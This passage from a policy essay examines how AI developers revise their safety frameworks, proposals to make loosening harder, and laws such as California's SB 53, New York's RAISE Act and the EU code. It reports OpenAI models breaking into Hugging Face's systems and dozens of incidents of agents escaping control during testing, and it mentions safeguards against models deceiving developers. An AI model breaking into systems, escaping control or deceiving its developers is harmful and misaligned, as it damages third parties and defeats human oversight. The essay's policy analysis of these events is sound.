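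| Yearly check of procedures | A reviewer that Anthropic hires | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No |
| External review of Risk Reports | The reviewer, within confidentiality limits | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, subject to redactions | The company withdraws access | No |

### Stricter rules for amendments

A company could give other people more time to object to a revision, or the power to refuse it. An AI developer could adopt a shorter version of Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay, publishing any loosening 60 days before it takes effect but applying any tightening at once. Staff, evaluators and officials could criticise the change during those 60 days, although a determined company could ignore them and wait for the period to end. The company would also need a faster way to loosen a rule in an emergency, such as when the rule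 turned out to make models less safe.

A company could also make its framework harder to loosen than to tighten, an approach modelled on the constitutions that Sánchez-Cuenca discusses. A simple majority of directors could tighten the framework, while loosening it might need two-thirds of them and the consent of a body like Anthropic's trust. A company that classified its own changes might call a loosening a clarification, so it would be safer to let the trust or an outside reviewer classify them, and to treat doubtful cases as loosening. If a revision tightened some parts and loosened others, the company could split it and adopt the stricter parts immediately.

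A company could also promise not to change a threshold or its safeguards while assessing a model against them. Because frontier developers test models almost continuously, a ban on all amendments during testing might never lift. A more practical rule would be to judge each model under the policy in force when its testing began. The company could then amend the policy at any time, but looser terms would apply only to models it began testing afterward.

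Finally, a company could require an outside reviewer's consent. Forethought proposes that a third party sign off on high-stakes decisions, and a company could extend this to amendments. A reviewer who gains nothing from a release has less reason to accept a convenient change. But if the reviewer bears none of the burden of a bad rule, they may also be too slow to let the company fix it, and Karnofsky's account of misdirected security work suggests that this burden can be substantial. It would help to set a deadline after which the change goes ahead unless the reviewer has given written reasons for refusing.

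Any of these rules would also have to restrict its own repeal. Otherwise, the board could delete the rule and then loosen the framework. A company could put the rule in its corporate charter, which directors usually can't change without a shareholder vote. This might add little at Anthropic. Fortune reported that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the trust's directors.

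### The 2025 and 2026 revisions under stricter rules

Suppose Anthropic had promised to judge each model under the policy in force when its testing began. Testing of Claude Opus 4 had almost certainly started when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so the old wording would still have applied. Anthropic would have had to show that its security met that wording, postpone the release, or admit a breach. Postponing would have done little for safety if the company was right that insiders added little to the danger, but the public would have learned whether Anthropic could meet its original standard.

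In February 2026, the same promise would have delayed the loosening of the lower AI research threshold but not prevented it. Anthropic had finished assessing Claude Opus 4.6 by then, but it already had its Mythos-class models. If it had begun testing them, it would have had to judge them against the old threshold and write an affirmative case for any that crossed it. The pause commitment would also have continued to apply to those models. Models that the company began testing later would have come under version 3.0.

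Requiring the trust's consent could have prevented both revisions. In May 2025, the trustees could have withheld consent until Anthropic said whether it was able to meet the old wording. They might still have accepted the company's argument about insiders.

The decision in February 2026 would have been harder. The trustees could have accepted the new duties to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap but refused to remove the pause commitment until the company offered a replacement, such as a default pause that named people could override. They might instead have agreed with Anthropic that a company should not promise to pause alone. Anthropic would then still have dropped the commitment, but with the approval of people who, according to Fortune, may not directly hold the company's stock.

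## Laws that hold a company to its published framework

A law can hold a company to its framework more firmly than an internal rule, which the company's board can usually repeal. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for failing to follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has similar requirements. These laws make it more costly for a company to breach its framework but do much less to deter revision, because in all three places a company may still rewrite its own framework.

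### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) imposes its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

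Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

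The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, internal use of models, and updates to the framework itself. The law does not specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be. A company could therefore raise a threshold considerably, as long as it still had a policy on thresholds.

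A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification" either. For example, Anthropic called its footnote change in version 2.2 minor, although the change loosened a security standard.

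The 30 days begin after the company makes the change. A company might amend its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser terms on 2 March, and publish the amendment on 31 March. But it would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the model. That report summarises the company's risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice that an assessment or step was missing.

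SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this provision if it loosened a rule to beat a rival but told the public the change was for safety, though the state would have to prove the company's real reason.

The act protects employees who work on risk from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated it and they report this to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

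Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The penalty also applies to breaches of the framework but not to properly published revisions. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to quietly ignore an inconvenient clause, which gives the company more reason to amend it. Outsiders benefit because they can see an amendment, but the clause is no more likely to survive.

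### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which introduced the replacement, requires the same yearly review and sets the same 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material change. Its content requirements are slightly stricter, since a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services carries out the law. The bill also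 has a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to clarify some terms without new legislation.

New York's final AI safety act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

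The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must adopt a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, though the public may see only a summary. The company must also send the office any update within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

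A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it. It must also keep the framework up to date with the state of the art, and may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. These requirements limit how far a company can weaken its framework, but the limit is uncertain because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can then challenge.

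The code also requires a framework to cover specific subjects, including harmful manipulation. This is probably why OpenAI brought manipulation back in its compliance document a year after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the full framework | The public, apart from justified redactions | The public, apart from justified redactions | The AI Office |
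| Must the company follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner after warning signs |
| After a change | Publish it with a justification within 30 days, if it is material | Publish it with a justification within 30 days, if it is material | Send it to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| May the company weaken its text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays state of the art and the remaining risk is acceptable |
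| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The European penalty could be far larger than the American ones. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to fine these companies was due to begin in August 2026.

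### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. The group claimed that OpenAI had breached its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

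OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. The company said it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before releasing the model.

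SB 53 gives that argument some support, because it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no similar excuse for failing to comply with a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty but not excuse the violation. Companies would then have much less power to interpret their own promises than they had when those promises were purely voluntary.

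The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed. So the case has not yet shown how a court would interpret an ambiguous framework.

Laws that hold a company to its published framework may penalise caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI applied the High rating anyway, which exposed it to the accusation that it had not followed its framework. A company that expects legal trouble for a precautionary High rating may wait for proof next time. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating precautionary ratings more leniently, though companies might then describe every rating as precautionary.

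Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which its framework requires it to halt development. If the framework was legally binding, continuing development might have broken the law as well as a promise.

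SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the break-in, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The law defines a critical safety incident mostly by its results, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

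California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. On 16 November he sued it under two broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the state, about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had also acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

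The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

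These older laws could constrain a developer more than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition law covers misleading claims wherever a company makes them, so a safety promise in a blog post can matter as much as one in a framework. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, and the company could not amend such an order as it can its own policy. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it found 100,000, each defendant could owe $250 million.

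Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their case, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a reason to be less candid. For example, METR's original escape clause would have required a developer to tell the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and a lawyer would now advise the company to be careful about making that statement in writing.

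### Promises to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business and its main risks. Under US law, investors can sue if the statement is wrong about something important or leaves out a fact they need to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

A safety framework can matter a great deal to investors, because a developer could lose most of its lead if it paused and could go bankrupt after a catastrophe. A company that told investors it followed its framework while secretly ignoring it would therefore risk a lawsuit. Securities law does not stop the company from weakening the framework, as long as it does not mislead investors.

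Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. It also warned, in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quotes this warning. Both disclosures inform the public about the risk, but neither commits the company to a particular response.

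Companies have a reason to hedge in securities filings. A warning that something may go wrong protects the company if it does, while investors can later call a firm promise false. Lawyers will usually prefer "we may delay a model" to "we will delay a model until our safeguards are ready".

Securities law is also meant to protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Shareholders normally sue to recover losses, so if a company drops an expensive safeguard and its share price rises, they have nothing to recover, even if everyone else is in more danger. Shareholders may not mind some extra caution, though, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay.

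American public companies must disclose changes to the code of ethics for their top executives, and any waivers from it, within four business days. This rule comes closer to what critics of revisable frameworks want. It doesn't cover safety frameworks, but a regulator could write a similar one for them. Including waivers would be useful because a company can depart from a rule without changing its text.

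### A reason to promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking a published promise, it has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of finishing a new security system by June. June is a good voluntary target, but if the date were legally binding, the company would have a 10% chance of violating it, so its lawyers may suggest December, or "as soon as practicable".

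SB 53's fines alone should not matter much to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, a 10% chance of one violation has an expected cost of $100,000. Investigations, court orders and bad publicity could cost far more, and may explain why a company would be cautious.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal duties from their voluntary policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the legal requirements through other public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires.

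| Document | Role | Strongest restriction | How the company changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Leadership decides after advice, and the board can overrule it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal compliance | Do not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Material changes go before two boards or their committees, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days |
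| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Delay a model in two situations | The board approves changes after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal compliance | Follow the thresholds and safeguards the company describes there | Under SB 53, Anthropic must publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |

OpenAI's documents fit the prediction fairly well. The compliance document is harder to change and requires less than the Preparedness Framework, which contains the explicit duty to halt. OpenAI published the compliance document less than four months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law by breaching the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI also had European requirements to meet, and it kept the duty to halt in the older document. The law may have changed where OpenAI puts its promises without reducing how much it promises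 overall.

Anthropic's case is less clear. It removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change seven months before the governor signed the law. Fear of SB 53 therefore cannot have started the revision, though it might have made the company less willing to keep a firm promise.

Keeping the legal framework separate from the voluntary policy can also preserve duties that a company drops from the policy. Anthropic removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three. The company must still address them in the framework it keeps to comply with the law.

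Keeping two documents may not protect a company from being sued over the stronger one. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits that description, so the attorney general could argue that the law covers it too. OpenAI could reply that it wrote a separate document to comply with the law. If the state won, companies would have reason to cut their voluntary policies to the legal minimum. If OpenAI won, a company could break its strongest promises without violating the duty to follow its framework, though the rules against misleading statements would still apply.

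Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by setting minimum safeguards themselves. A company could then no longer lower its legal duties by writing a weaker framework, and it would have less reason to fear promising more.

### Common rules for every developer

Amodei proposed going further in his second essay on pacing AI development, at the end of November 2026. He outlined five principles for federal legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

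Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, under Amodei's plan, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training that was too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

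OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. In August 2026, it became the first major developer to call for amendments to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, it wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These amendments would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but they would not limit how fast a company trains its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but his support commits the company to much less than a law would.

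Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies would benefit from rules intended to restrain them. One reason to worry is that compliance has fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. Leading companies also have more staff to help draft the rules, and may write their own methods into them.

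A revenue threshold like California's reduces the burden on small companies, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most of the rules. The effect of a pacing law also depends on whom it covers. If every developer has to wait 90 days between model generations, a company that is three months behind may stay that far behind. If only frontier developers have to wait, their rivals can catch up, and the law hurts the incumbents most. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to examine the details of a pacing law, but it doesn't show that every such law would protect the leaders.

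### What legislators would have to decide

A rule that bound all American developers would settle part of the dispute over revisable frameworks. A developer could no longer drop a required safeguard because a model had become valuable. It would also have less reason to want to, since its American rivals would face the same requirement, though it could still cite competition from foreign developers. The rule could also have an official decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would relieve the company's staff of some of the pressure Karnofsky describes.

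The law would not make it easier to write good rules for models that do not yet exist. If 90 days were the wrong waiting period, Congress might take years to correct it, while Anthropic could change its own 14-day wait in an afternoon. Lawmakers could let an agency adjust the details, but then they would have to decide how freely the agency could loosen them. California faced this choice with SB 53. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's technology department can recommend changes each year but cannot make them.

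Legislators also loosen rules before they take effect. To address opponents' concerns, California's lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York weakened its law after the governor had signed it but before companies faced its penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a first violation could originally have cost a company up to $10 million and a later one up to $30 million, and that the amendment cut both maximums by 90%.

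New York's lawmakers had to amend the law in public. They introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the governor signed it 80 days later, after votes in both chambers. Anyone who objected had time to read the text and contact a legislator before it became law. By contrast, when Anthropic removed its pause commitment, the public didn't see the new policy until after the board had approved it.

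A state's rules can also stop applying without the state revising them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Congress could replace California's requirements with weaker ones, and a federal agency might release a single developer from some of them by signing a contract that conflicts with them.
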